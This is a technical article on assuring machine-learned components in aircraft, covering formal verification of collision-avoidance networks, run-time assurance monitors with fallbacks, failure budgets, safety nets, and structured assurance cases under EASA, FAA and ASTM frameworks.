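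A later study, *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance* (2023), analysed the five of the 45 ACAS Xu networks that handle aircraft at the same height, along with the switching between them. The analysis guaranteed safety in every scenario tested, even with some uncertainty about the starting positions. This result is closer to what an authority needs than a property of a single output, but it covers only the chosen scenarios. Because VNN-COMP examines only the network, closed-loop problems of this kind now have their own annual comparison, described by Sasaki (2026) in *ARCH-COMP26 AINNCS*.

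### A counterexample at the minimum distance

Unlike ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance network developed at Boeing had no lookup table to define the right answers. It learned by trial and error in a simulator, with a penalty for coming within 2,000 metres of another aircraft and a reward for returning to its route. It had eight inputs, 128 ReLU nodes and one output, the rate of turn. After the network had flown in a controlled experiment with two light aircraft, *Verifying an Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Network with Marabou* (Liu, Cofer and Osipychev, 2023) examined it with Marabou, the successor to Reluplex.

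*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes how a neural network behaved in six situations where a pilot would know roughly what to do. The network behaved as expected in only one. When both aircraft fly in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart, it always turns away from the intruder. One unintended behaviour is that it doesn't turn away from an incoming intruder at the minimum distance.

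To study that boundary, Liu and colleagues placed the aircraft exactly 2,000 metres apart and asked whether the network could choose a turn that brought them closer together. They found such cases for every intruder direction they sampled.

The network could change the heading by at most 3 degrees in each one-second step. If the two headings differed by more than that, the distance would grow or shrink whatever the network did. The team therefore considered only headings within 3 degrees of each other, so that each counterexample was a mistake the network could have avoided.

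A reviewer would still have to judge how dangerous the mistake is. The analysis assumed that the aircraft fly at equal speeds. After a turn of up to 3 degrees the wrong way, their headings differ by at most 6 degrees, so at 60 metres per second they approach each other at no more than about 6 metres per second and would take more than five minutes to close a 2,000-metre gap. A reviewer might therefore call this a breach of the separation rule and not an imminent collision, unless the network keeps turning the wrong way. The failures in the other situations, including a head-on approach, are harder to excuse.

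Someone also has to decide whether the aircraft could ever reach the state in the counterexample. Liu and colleagues didn't trace a flight from a normal starting point to the violation, but suggested this as future work. They thought the likely cause was incomplete training, because the simulator rarely produced these situations, and they proposed adding the counterexamples to the training data. After retraining, the team would have to repeat every proof, including the one that succeeded.

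The study also shows how a solver's limits affect what is verified. Marabou couldn't handle the function at the network's output, so the team removed it and converted the results by hand. Two inputs were linked by a trigonometric formula that Marabou couldn't express, so the team held one angle constant in each analysis. A reviewer has to check such changes because the proof applies only to the modified problem.

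### Bounding the error cell by cell

The properties so far describe particular situations, but Collins Aerospace has been working on a more general guarantee that a network's error stays below a limit everywhere in its range of operation. In the method described in *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* (Clavière, 2025), engineers divide the input space into cells and use a bound-based solver to prove that the error never exceeds the limit in each cell. Where the proof fails, they add data, divide the cell into smaller ones and try again. Clavière reports that Collins has verified an avionics function this way.

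Suppose a network estimates fuel consumption from height and speed, and the true figure in one cell is known to lie between 98 and 102 units. If the solver shows that the network's output in that cell lies between 97 and 104, the error can't be more than 6 units. If the limit is 5 units, the proof fails and the engineers divide the cell. Smaller cells usually help because both ranges become narrower.

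The result is stronger than a statistical bound because it doesn't depend on sampling chance or on how often each condition occurs. But it needs a trustworthy range for the true answer in every cell, including between the known data points. For fuel consumption, a specialist can justify that range from physics or a detailed calculation. The range can also be justified when a network replaces an existing algorithm, as in the cruise-level function for which Collins agreed with the FAA on a means of compliance.

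Computing time rises steeply with the number of inputs. If engineers divide each input into 100 parts, two inputs give 100², or 10⁴, cells, and five inputs give 10¹⁰. At 1,000 cells per second, checking takes 10 seconds for two inputs and about 116 days for five. The Boeing network has eight inputs, which would give 10¹⁶ cells and take more than 300,000 years to check.

Engineers can reduce the number of cells by using large ones where the network's output changes slowly and small ones where it changes quickly. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) applied this kind of adaptive splitting to a collision-avoidance network and found that the bounds became more accurate as the smallest allowed cells shrank. The reduction can be large, but it depends on the network, and the number of cells still grows with each extra input.

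A partial proof may also reduce the testing needed. If proofs rule out errors in conditions that make up 90 per cent of operations, only the other 10 per cent can contribute to the error rate. *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results* (2024) develops this idea for generalisation bounds, the statistical limits that EASA asks for. The work is still theoretical, and it depends on knowing how often each condition occurs, which remains uncertain because the data may not be representative.

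### Why camera images are different

A network that takes a small black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs. Dividing each pixel's range into just two parts, dark and light, gives 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ cells, a number with more than 3,000 digits. Even faster computers could not check them all. Nearly all the cells would also be irrelevant, because a random pattern of dark and light pixels doesn't look like anything a camera would see.

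The more basic problem is defining the property to be proved. "The intruder is within 2,000 metres" describes one of the network's inputs, but "there is a runway in this image" doesn't describe any pixel or simple combination of pixels. To prove that a network recognises a runway, an engineer would have to define mathematically which possible images show one, whether in rain, at dusk, half hidden by a hangar or covered in snow. No agreed definition exists, and an engineer who had one could write a conventional program instead of using a network.

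Researchers therefore prove a narrower property. They take an image that a person has labelled and prove that the network's answer stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount, often one step on a scale from 0 to 255. If the image shows a runway, the proof doesn't show that the network would recognise that runway from a different angle, because moving the camera changes many pixels by much more than one step.

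One of the VNN-COMP tests uses camera movement. Its networks identify indoor objects, and the allowed movements include a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. An aircraft approaching at 70 metres per second travels a hundredth of a millimetre in about a seventh of a microsecond. Proofs covering such small movements would be needed in enormous numbers for a whole approach, and each would still apply only to the scene as modelled.

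Another approach replaces the camera with a second network that generates images. Kaulen and colleagues describe a test based on an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway. The generator takes the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings, and produces the image for the steering network. The combined network has only four inputs, so a solver can examine it as it would ACAS Xu. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. If the generator can't produce an image of the sun reflected in a wet taxiway, the proof doesn't cover that case, and people have to judge whether the omission matters.

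Given these limits, Cofer, who works for Collins, suggested that authorities begin with two groups of networks. The first is networks that perform level D functions, which applicants could test as black boxes. The second is networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs. He thought applicants could take these as high as level A if they justified the absence of unintended behaviour with proofs, conventional mathematics or extremely dense testing. He excluded networks that process images. EASA's initial limit of level C applies even to networks with a few numerical inputs. There is a technical case for relaxing that limit, at least for the smallest networks, because a proof can supply evidence that code review no longer can.

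### What EASA and the FAA have concluded

EASA worked with Collins on a project called ForMuLA (*Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*) and published the results in April 2023. It concluded that formal methods can help meet learning-assurance objectives for a model's stability, robustness, and compliance with intended behaviour. Stability concerns small disturbances around normal inputs, while robustness also covers inputs near or beyond the edge of the operational design domain.

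A proof can supply evidence for two objectives in EASA's 2021 draft, which Brat quotes in *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*. One is for the applicant to verify the trained model's behaviour against its requirements and record which method covers each requirement. The other is to analyse the robustness or stability of the learning algorithm and the trained model. Neither objective covers whether the requirements are complete.

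The ForMuLA example was a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last, for use by maintenance staff on the ground. Collins had also contributed networks for this task to VNN-COMP, with 400 to 800 inputs each. That is far too many to divide into cells, so the properties apply mostly to small changes around real measurements. One type of property requires the estimate to remain stable when between 2 and 16 of the inputs vary by 5 to 40 per cent. Another requires the estimate to move in the right direction when certain inputs change. For instance, it shouldn't increase when the bearing vibrates more.

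These checks are useful, and engineers can explain why each one makes sense. But the estimator didn't control an aircraft, and EASA said the tools needed further development before they could handle larger applications. EASA passed the results to the MLEAP project, which it planned to try out on cases including ACAS Xu and a vision system for maintenance inspections.

*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026), the FAA's final report on its own research project, evaluates current verification and validation methods and concludes that aviation needs better ways to manage uncertainty in learned models. It recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI, along with more research on real-time monitoring and on how people work with AI. This is more cautious than the claim by Bezzecchi and colleagues that existing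 processes are enough for new machine-learning algorithms. The research ran from September 2021 to September 2024, so it predates the latest solvers, but faster solvers wouldn't remove the need for a standard that specifies which properties to prove and how much each proof should count toward certification.

### The network and the code that flies

Most of these proofs apply to a network as a set of equations with exact numbers, but the aircraft runs a program that stores numbers with limited precision and rounds the result of each operation. In Cofer's outline of the draft standard ARP6983, engineers first verify the trained model, then check its implementation by conventional means, and finally show that the program on the aircraft's computer preserves the properties they proved.

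Because of rounding, the result of a calculation can depend on the order of its operations. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the first sum rounds back to 100,000,000. Subtracting first gives 1. A graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order from the computer used in training, so the two can produce different results. For this reason, some counterexamples at VNN-COMP in 2025 broke the property on one type of hardware but not on another, so Kaulen and colleagues had to publish two sets of results, one with no tolerance and one that allowed a difference of a millionth.

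Rounding errors can also make a solver's proof wrong. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic because exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and restored its equations if the error was too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this didn't guarantee a correct proof. Some newer tools account for rounding in their bounds. The VNN-COMP organisers hope eventually to require every solver to produce proofs that can be checked separately.

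An applicant can allow for rounding by proving the property with a margin. Suppose a solver shows that "clear of conflict" always scores at least 0.01 higher than the best turn, and engineers show that rounding on the aircraft's computer can't change any score by more than 0.001. The difference between two scores can then change by at most 0.002, so the advice stays the same. The applicant still has to show that the program loads the right weights and multiplies them in the right order. This is a conventional software task, and tests or a proof under DO-333 can earn credit for it.

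For networks with very few inputs, engineers can check the program directly. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) proposes rounding each input to one of a fixed set of values before it reaches the network, then running the program on every combination of those values. This requires no solver, and the results include any rounding the computer does. With two inputs and 1,000 values each, a computer can run all million cases in seconds. With five inputs there are 10¹⁵ cases, which would take almost 32 years at a million per second, so engineers would have to round the inputs much more coarsely and show that the function can tolerate the loss of precision.

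## Guarding an unproven component with a run-time monitor

No solver can yet prove that a neural network will recognise a runway in every camera image it might receive. Engineers can instead prove properties of a simpler part that can overrule the network. This approach, called run-time assurance, uses a monitor that watches the aircraft in flight and hands control to a trusted fallback before the aircraft crosses a safety limit. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the approach to the "simplex architecture" of 1998, in which a simple, reliable controller protects a complicated one that performs better.

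Suppose a neural network decides when a delivery drone climbs and descends, and the drone must stay at least 30 metres above the ground. A monitor compares the drone's height and descent rate with a threshold. If the drone crosses the threshold, a switch disconnects the network and connects the fallback, a conventional autopilot that stops the descent and climbs. Another trusted component checks the sensor data first, for example by rejecting heights that the altimeter can't measure.

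The monitor in this example can be much simpler than the network because it only has to check whether the fallback can still stop the descent in time, regardless of why the drone is descending.

### When the monitor has to act

The system is safe if, in every state where the monitor has not yet acted, the fallback can still keep the aircraft within its limits. For the drone, a state is a height and a descent rate. The recovery set, R, contains every state from which the fallback can keep the drone above 30 metres from then on. A drone at 31 metres descending at 20 metres per second is within its limit but outside R, because nothing can stop its descent within one metre.

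The monitor therefore has to act while the drone is still in R. It also has to allow for two imperfections. Its measurements contain errors, and the network stays in control for a short time after each check. Let T be the longest time between one measurement and the moment when a switch based on the next one takes effect. The network may keep control only if:

Reach(x, T) ⊆ R, for every state x that is consistent with the measurement

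Reach(x, T) is the set of states the drone could enter from x within time T, whatever the network commands. The proof goes one check at a time. If the condition held at the last check, the drone is still in R when the next decision takes effect. If the condition holds again, the network continues; otherwise, the fallback takes over from a state in R and keeps the drone within its limit. The only other requirement is that the flight starts in a state that meets the condition.

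Delay and measurement error greatly increase the height at which the monitor must act. Suppose the fallback can reduce the descent rate by 5 metres per second every second. From 20 metres per second, the drone loses 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres before it stops descending. Let T be half a second, and suppose the network could steepen the descent as quickly as the fallback can reduce it. The drone could then lose 10.6 metres before the fallback takes over and another 50.6 metres afterwards. If the measured descent rate may also be wrong by 1 metre per second and the height by 5 metres, the total rises to about 71 metres. The monitor therefore has to act at about 101 metres above the ground, instead of the 70 metres that would be enough without delay or error.

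*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) develops a version of this condition for aircraft that rely on learned perception. In a simulated drone landing, the controller always kept an escape route available and used it to abandon the landing when perception failed. The simulation used a perfect monitor, so it tested whether the escape would work but not whether a real monitor would detect the failure.

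The proof doesn't use the network's weights, so it works for a network of any size. It depends on how quickly the drone can change speed, how long the switch takes and how wrong the sensors can be, all of which engineers have to measure. People also have to use hazard analysis to decide whether 30 metres is high enough, which limits matter besides height, and whether climbing away could take the drone into other traffic. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) applies one such analysis to a neural network controller with this kind of protection.

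### The ASTM standard

The standards organisation ASTM first published a practice for run-time assurance in 2017. The current version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, is meant for uncrewed aircraft but says that it may also suit parts of crewed ones.

F3269 separates the limit the aircraft must never cross from the threshold at which the monitor acts. The gap between them is the recovery region. If the aircraft enters this region and the fallback brings it back, the monitor may return control to the network. If the fallback can only hold the aircraft there, the fallback keeps control. If the aircraft crosses the outer limit, the system has failed.

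The designer must also work out the coverage, the set of conditions in which both a monitor and a fallback work. If the drone's altimeter works only below 800 metres and the fallback needs an airspeed of at least 10 metres per second, the network may fly only when both conditions hold. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that a designer has to fill any gap in coverage with another monitor or fallback, or prohibit flight there.

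Other requirements cover the switch itself. The designer must measure every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, prevent sudden jolts, and ensure exactly one source is in command at any time. ASTM also recommends preventing rapid switching back and forth, and tells designers not to use a monitor to make up for a badly designed controller.

The standard doesn't set a maximum rate of missed events or false alarms. The applicant has to derive those figures from the safety assessment, and the authority still has to accept them.

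### The failure budget

Suppose the network would break a limit once in 1,000 flight hours without protection, and the monitor misses one such event in 10,000. If the two are independent, the combined rate is:

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ per flight hour

This rate just meets the limit for a hazardous failure condition but is a hundred times too high for a catastrophic one. To meet the catastrophic limit of 10⁻⁹, the monitor could miss no more than one event in a million. Failures of the fallback also count toward the limit. If it fails in one of every 10,000 activations, it adds another 10⁻⁷.

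The failure rate is much higher if the network and the monitor share a sensor. Suppose 1 per cent of the network's dangerous errors come from water on a camera lens, and the monitor misses them because it uses the same camera. Those errors alone cause 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, a hundred times the rate calculated above. Using two cameras might not solve the problem, because low sun can blind both.

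Testing the monitor is more practical than testing the whole system to 10⁻⁹, but still demanding. By the 3/p rule, a claim of one miss in 10,000 needs about 30,000 independent dangerous events without a miss. Waiting for the network to produce them would take 30 million flight hours, so engineers have to create failures deliberately, and those may not resemble the ones that occur in service. A proof of the switching condition can rule out errors in the monitor's logic. The budget then depends mainly on sensor and hardware failures and wrong assumptions.

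### Taxiing by camera

Researchers at Boeing and Collins Aerospace tried the architecture on an aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a runway or taxiway. A neural network estimated the aircraft's distance from the centre line. According to Assured Autonomy, the US defence research programme that helped fund the work, the researchers used Boeing's Deep Taxi platform. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) gives a limit of 2 metres on either side of the line for a similar system.

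*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes three monitors that estimated the same distance by conventional means. One used GPS velocity, one used acceleration measurements, and one used ordinary image processing to find the painted line. A selector chose the monitor with the most reliable estimate. Another component predicted where the aircraft would stop and ordered it to continue, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance and gave the network time to improve its estimate, which avoided some unnecessary stops on the runway. The team generated the selector and the component that gave these orders from formal specifications, with proofs that they were correct.

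The team created two bad networks. It trained one only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and trained the other on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. These demonstrations show that the design can protect the aircraft from an obvious defect in the network, but Cofer gives no figures for how often the monitors would miss one.

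The three monitors were also less independent than they appeared. The image-processing monitor could reset the GPS monitor's position, and either of them could supply the starting position for the acceleration monitor. An error in reading the painted line could therefore spread to all three.

*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) later simulated camera-guided taxiing with a failure detector that slowed the aircraft each time it flagged an image. The aircraft resumed normal taxiing when the images improved and stopped if they didn't. This fallback kept the aircraft on the runway in two examples where the network alone steered it off. The extra checks increased the time between commands from 30 to 40 milliseconds, and the switching condition has to include that delay.

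Cofer also describes a monitor for Boeing's collision-avoidance network. The monitor predicted the aircraft's path under the network's plan and under a conventional backup plan, compared both with the other aircraft's predicted path, and chose between the plans. The tests included a deliberately defective network. Such a monitor could catch a turn towards the other aircraft, like those the solver had found in Boeing's network, provided the other aircraft flew roughly as predicted.

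### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The US Air Force has used run-time assurance on F-16 fighters for years. Its automatic ground-collision avoidance system compares the aircraft's predicted path with the terrain. If a crash is imminent, the system takes control from the pilot, flies a recovery manoeuvre and hands control back when the path is clear. ASTM uses this type of system as its first example, with the pilot as the unassured component. Even a licensed pilot may lose consciousness or become disoriented.

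*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a student pilot who passed out over Arizona during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds before an automatic safety system pulled it out of the dive. At more than 900 feet per second, the aircraft would have fallen at least 450 feet further if the system had acted half a second later.

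The system waits until after a human pilot would have pulled up, according to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023). This keeps it from interfering with deliberate low flying. The same paper notes that the system contains no neural network, so its record can't show how well a monitor would handle the errors of a learned component.

The record is still good evidence for the architecture. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023), which is otherwise cautious about monitors, cites work on this system as compelling evidence that run-time assurance works well in aviation. But the problem suits the method unusually well, because terrain doesn't move, engineers can map it in advance, and pulling up is nearly always the right response.

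### Safety nets for collision-avoidance networks

In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (August 2026) guarded against neural networks' mistakes with corrections stored before flight, without monitoring the flight itself. They used simplified, open-source versions of two ACAS X collision-avoidance systems, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs or descents. They trained networks to reproduce complete lookup tables of the right advice, then ran the networks on every entry and stored a correction for each mistake. In flight, the software looks for a stored correction first and uses the network only if there is none.

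| | Horizontal advice | Vertical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table entries per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

Both systems would fit on a current flight management computer with 512 megabytes of memory. On a workstation, they gave advice in less than a ten-thousandth of a second, while ACAS X updates its advice about once a second.

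The combined system is built so that it always agrees with the table. This approach requires a complete table that already gives the right advice and is small enough for every entry to be checked. No such table exists for recognising a runway in a camera image. The guarantee also covers only the table's grid points. In flight, the software rounds each situation to the nearest point, whereas the original systems calculate a value between neighbouring points.

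Christensen and colleagues stress that their systems are much smaller than the real ones. In the horizontal version, for instance, both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. The researchers estimate that covering the full range of conditions would take about 1.2 billion entries per network.

The memory saving is less convincing than it looks. The study compares its systems with a table of at least 4 GiB for ACAS X, but the simplified tables have only about 2.2 million and 36.5 million entries in total. Storing the best advice for each entry in one byte would take about 2 MiB and 35 MiB, less than either safety net needs, and would give the same answers. A more compact format might reverse this for the vertical system, which the researchers think they could shrink to about 20 MiB. The method may well save memory on the full systems, but they haven't tested it at that size.

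They also argue that a safety net meets several of EASA's objectives, including the one on generalisation, because the error at the grid points is zero. No available source shows EASA endorsing that argument. Fenn and colleagues had examined an earlier version of the design and concluded that its main benefits were lower memory and power use. They saw no reason to lower the network's assurance level, because its advice goes straight to the aircraft most of the time.

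### How much credit a monitor earns

Advocates want certification to depend mostly on the monitor. Nagarajan and colleagues, who include FAA and Boeing staff, present run-time assurance as a way to install functions that authorities would otherwise never accept. The monitor, switch and fallback would need the assurance level that the function requires, for example level A, while the neural network could have little or no development assurance. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* calls this the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers until engineers can prove more about neural networks.

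Another benefit, according to ASTM, is that companies could update the unproven function after approval with few changes to the certification, avoiding much of the work that comes with retraining an approved network. However, if the new network broke limits once in 100 hours instead of once in 1,000, the combined failure rate would rise tenfold with the same monitor. So the applicant would still need evidence about the network's error rate, unless the safety argument assumed that the network could fail at any time.

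Fenn and colleagues, who work in industry, at the University of York and for NASA, would give a monitor less credit. They apply the usual rule for paired parts, so a learned component behind level A protection still has to reach at least level C. An applicant can take this reduction only once, so a company that has already used it for a separate backup system can't use it again for a monitor. The monitor must also detect every relevant failure in all operating conditions, and no failure of the learned component may disable it. Fenn and colleagues think separating the parts could meet the last condition, but doubt whether anyone can meet the others with a learned component.

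EASA's guidance is also cautious. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it does not lower the required assurance level merely because the learned component sits within a larger system. This does not rule out a reduction when a monitor is shown to contain the component's errors. A level C network inside a level A wrapper would also stay within EASA's initial limit for learned components, but a network with no assurance would not meet Fenn's conditions.

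The credit should therefore depend on what the monitor can detect. The case for credit is strong for the drone's monitor, because it measures height with its own sensor and engineers can prove its switching condition. The case is weaker for a monitor that checks whether a camera image is too unfamiliar. Fenn and colleagues point out that many such monitors are themselves learned, so the applicant has a second network to certify. Cofer raised the same concern in 2020, asking whether engineers could make monitors and fallbacks that were easier to verify than the network.

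### Functions with no safe fallback

The aerospace research cooperative AVSI (2020) reported on a project that studied when a simplex architecture cannot work. One such case is a function with no safe alternative. A taxiing aircraft can stop, but an aircraft in the air has to keep flying and eventually land. A pilotless aircraft can abandon one landing and climb away, but it will run out of fuel if its landing system keeps failing. An aircraft gliding without engine power can't climb away even once. In terms of the switching condition, the recovery set is empty or shrinks as the flight goes on.

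The applicant can add a fallback landing system that doesn't use the network, such as radio guidance at selected airports. If the fallback can handle every landing, the applicant has to explain why the network is needed. The network might allow smoother flights or use less memory. But if the applicant wants the network for landing at airports without radio guidance, the fallback doesn't cover those landings.

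If a perception network fails to detect another aircraft, it reports clear sky, and both its output and the aircraft's own motion look normal. The monitor therefore needs another way to detect the traffic, such as radar or the other aircraft's radio signal, although many small aircraft and all birds transmit no such signal.

### False alarms

An unnecessary intervention can itself be dangerous. A taxiing aircraft that halts for no reason may block a runway where another aircraft is about to land. MCAS on the 737 MAX shows how badly an automatic intervention can go wrong when a sensor gives a false reading, although MCAS wasn't a run-time monitor.

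Suppose the monitor raises a false alarm once in 100 flight hours, while the network makes a dangerous error once in 1,000. Ten out of every 11 interventions are unnecessary. If one unnecessary intervention in 100,000 causes a fatal accident, false alarms cause fatal accidents at a rate of 10⁻² × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁷ per hour, the same as the rate of missed errors in the earlier budget. Making the monitor more sensitive would reduce missed errors but increase false alarms, and past some point the aircraft would become less safe.

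Better sensors and shorter delays improve both rates, because the monitor can wait longer before acting. For the drone, removing the delay and measurement errors would lower the trigger height from 101 to 70 metres, letting the network control the drone in the 31 metres between. A gentler first response also helps, such as the order to slow down in the taxiing demonstration. The applicant still has to include false activation in the hazard assessment and give it its own severity class, since a monitor that can cause a catastrophe by activating falsely needs the same rigour as one whose failure to act can be catastrophic.

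## Joining proofs and human judgement in one safety argument

By this stage an applicant has a hazard assessment, review records, test results, perhaps some proofs, and a failure budget for the monitor. None of these shows on its own that the system is safe, so someone has to explain how they fit together, and the authority has to decide whether the explanation is convincing. An assurance case puts that explanation in writing so that others can look for flaws in it.

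British regulators have long expected safety cases for nuclear plants, offshore platforms and military aircraft. Civil aviation has mostly not used them for software, because DO-178C lists objectives and leaves the argument behind them implicit. An applicant with a machine-learned component has no such list at the higher assurance levels, so has to make the argument explicitly.

### The parts of an assurance case

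An assurance case for the delivery drone starts with the claim that its monitor keeps it at least 30 metres above the ground, then breaks that claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each one directly. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s, represents the result as a tree.

| Part | Shape in GSN | Drone example |
|---|---|---|
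| Claim | Rectangle | The drone stays at least 30 metres above the ground |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | Delivery flights over open country, carrying one parcel |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | Argue separately about the switching logic, the sensors and the fallback |
| Subclaim | Rectangle | The monitor hands over control in time |
| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | Height readings are never wrong by more than 5 metres |
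| Evidence | Circle | Proof of the switching condition |

A good case also records doubts, which specialists call defeaters, and their answers. For example, a heavy parcel might weaken the fallback. If the fallback can slow the descent by only 4 metres per second every second instead of 5, the monitor has to act at about 115 metres above the ground instead of 101. The engineers could raise the threshold or limit the parcel's weight. If they record both the doubt and the answer, a colleague who later wants to carry heavier parcels can see what depends on the weight.

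The proof supports only the subclaim about switching. Flight tests have to support the figures for the sensors and the fallback. People have to judge whether the three subclaims together are enough. Here they aren't, because a motor failure could bring the drone down no matter what commands the fallback sends.

### Intent, correctness and innocuity

Applicants can structure an assurance case in many ways, so an authority can't be sure what it will receive. The Overarching Properties fix the top of the argument and leave the rest to the applicant. An FAA-sponsored working group presented them in 2016 and published the current wording in 2019. Daw and Holloway, in *From Skepticism to Understanding*, explain the three properties:

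- **Intent.** The written description of what the product should do is correct and complete, compared with what the people who need it want. Their wishes include the needs that the safety assessment and the regulations impose.
- **Correctness.** The product does what the description says, under all the operating conditions that engineers can foresee.
- **Innocuity.** Any part of the product that the description doesn't call for has no unacceptable effect on safety.

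For the drone, intent covers whether 30 metres is the right limit, and correctness covers whether the monitor and the fallback enforce it. Innocuity would rule out a leftover test routine that could switch the monitor off in flight.

The working group first tried to write criteria for deciding whether a product has the properties. Case studies in 2018 exposed weaknesses in that approach, and the group published the properties without the criteria. Applicants now write an argument that their particular product has the properties, and an assessor has to read and judge that argument.

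*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) objects that the properties are too abstract to serve as a complete means of compliance and need refining before anyone can apply them. Daw and Holloway reply that the abstraction is deliberate, because it lets the same three properties cover conventional software, code generators and neural networks. They list more than a dozen case studies, which show that engineers can write such arguments but not that an authority would approve an aircraft based on one.

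A more serious limit is that the framework assumes that the people who want the product know enough to say what it should do, and that the safety assessment, which is outside its scope, is sound. An applicant has to state these assumptions but doesn't have to justify them. Both were false for the 737 MAX. MCAS might well have passed on all three properties if judged against Boeing's own safety assessment.

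### A runway-alignment system at level A

In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) applied the properties to a function whose failure could be catastrophic. The team came from General Electric's successor companies, and the FAA sponsored the work, but it isn't FAA policy. The hypothetical system would keep an aircraft straight on the runway after touchdown, for example when the pilots are incapacitated. The team considered one version that a person can override and another with nobody in control, and assumed level A for both. EASA's initial limits would exclude a learned component from either version.

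Three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing, photograph the runway. Each camera has its own perception unit, in which a filter rejects unsuitable images and a neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to that line. The flight management system compares the three sets of estimates and sends a correction to the autopilot.

The team looked for failure conditions at three levels:

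| Level | Failure condition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | Loss of steering | The aircraft can't land safely |
| Whole system | Incorrect steering | The aircraft can't land safely |
| Perception units | No correction data from any of the three | The flight management system may not find the right path |
| Perception units | Dangerously misleading data from the three combined | The flight management system may choose a wrong path |
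| Neural network | Noise, tilt or distortion that the training data didn't include | The network gives a wrong correction |
| Neural network | Inputs that have changed since training, for example after a sensor update | The filter rejects the images and the network gives no output |

Paul and colleagues say that the list isn't exhaustive. They count any behaviour of the network that can contribute to a higher-level failure as a failure condition. This includes a wrong answer for an ordinary image the network hasn't seen before. In one sense the network hasn't failed in that case, since nobody expects it to be right every time, but they include the error because it can still steer the aircraft off the runway.

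The network cannot detect such an error because it has no information beyond its training data. The team therefore put the protection in the flight management system, which must signal a failure when all three estimates disagree for ten cycles in a row.

That rule leaves gaps. If low sun causes the same error in two cameras' estimates, the estimates agree and the system announces nothing. In the version with nobody in control, an announcement doesn't keep the aircraft on the runway. The requirement also doesn't specify how long a cycle lasts. At ten cycles per second, an aircraft rolling at 50 metres per second covers 50 metres before the announcement, and at one cycle per second it covers 500. Paul and colleagues describe the three-way redundancy as a simple illustration, so these are faults in the example, but an applicant would have to fix all of them.

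The top-level requirement has a gap too. It requires the perception unit to compute the angle between the aircraft and the runway's centre line, but not the sideways distance between them, and it sets no accuracy for the angle. An aircraft can run parallel to the centre line with its wheels on the grass. A proof that the software met this requirement would not reveal the gap.

### Sorting the premises

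Each property depends on several premises, and an applicant has to support each premise with evidence. Paul and colleagues don't prescribe how. The table sorts the main premises by the kind of evidence that could settle them.

| Property | Premise | What can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The requirements are correct and complete | Judgement |
| Intent | Engineers can verify the requirements | Judgement, from a review of the verification plan |
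| Intent | The training data suit the operating conditions and contain no wrong or malicious samples | Measurement of coverage and labelling errors, and judgement of which conditions matter |
| Intent | The network never receives inputs outside the scope of its training | Proof for simple numerical ranges, measurement of the filter's error rate for images |
| Correctness | The team trained the network as planned, on the intended data | Measurement: compare the records and data files, or repeat the training |
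| Correctness | The data for the final check represent the operating conditions | Measurement and judgement |
| Correctness | The trained network meets its requirements | Measurement, with proofs for some narrow properties |
| Correctness | The version on the aircraft's computer meets them too | Measurement, with proofs for parts of the program |
| Innocuity | The safety assessment has found every failure condition of the network | Judgement |
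| Innocuity | A requirement on the network, or on the equipment that uses its output, deals with each one | Judgement, with proofs for simple logic such as the comparison of three estimates |

The most important step in the safety argument has no proof. Since nobody can trace parts of a neural network to requirements, Paul and colleagues argue for innocuity indirectly: if the assessment has found every failure condition, and a requirement deals with each, then no part of the network can do unacceptable harm. This reasoning is valid, but it depends on the list of failure conditions being complete, which they concede is hard to prove mathematically for real-world systems.

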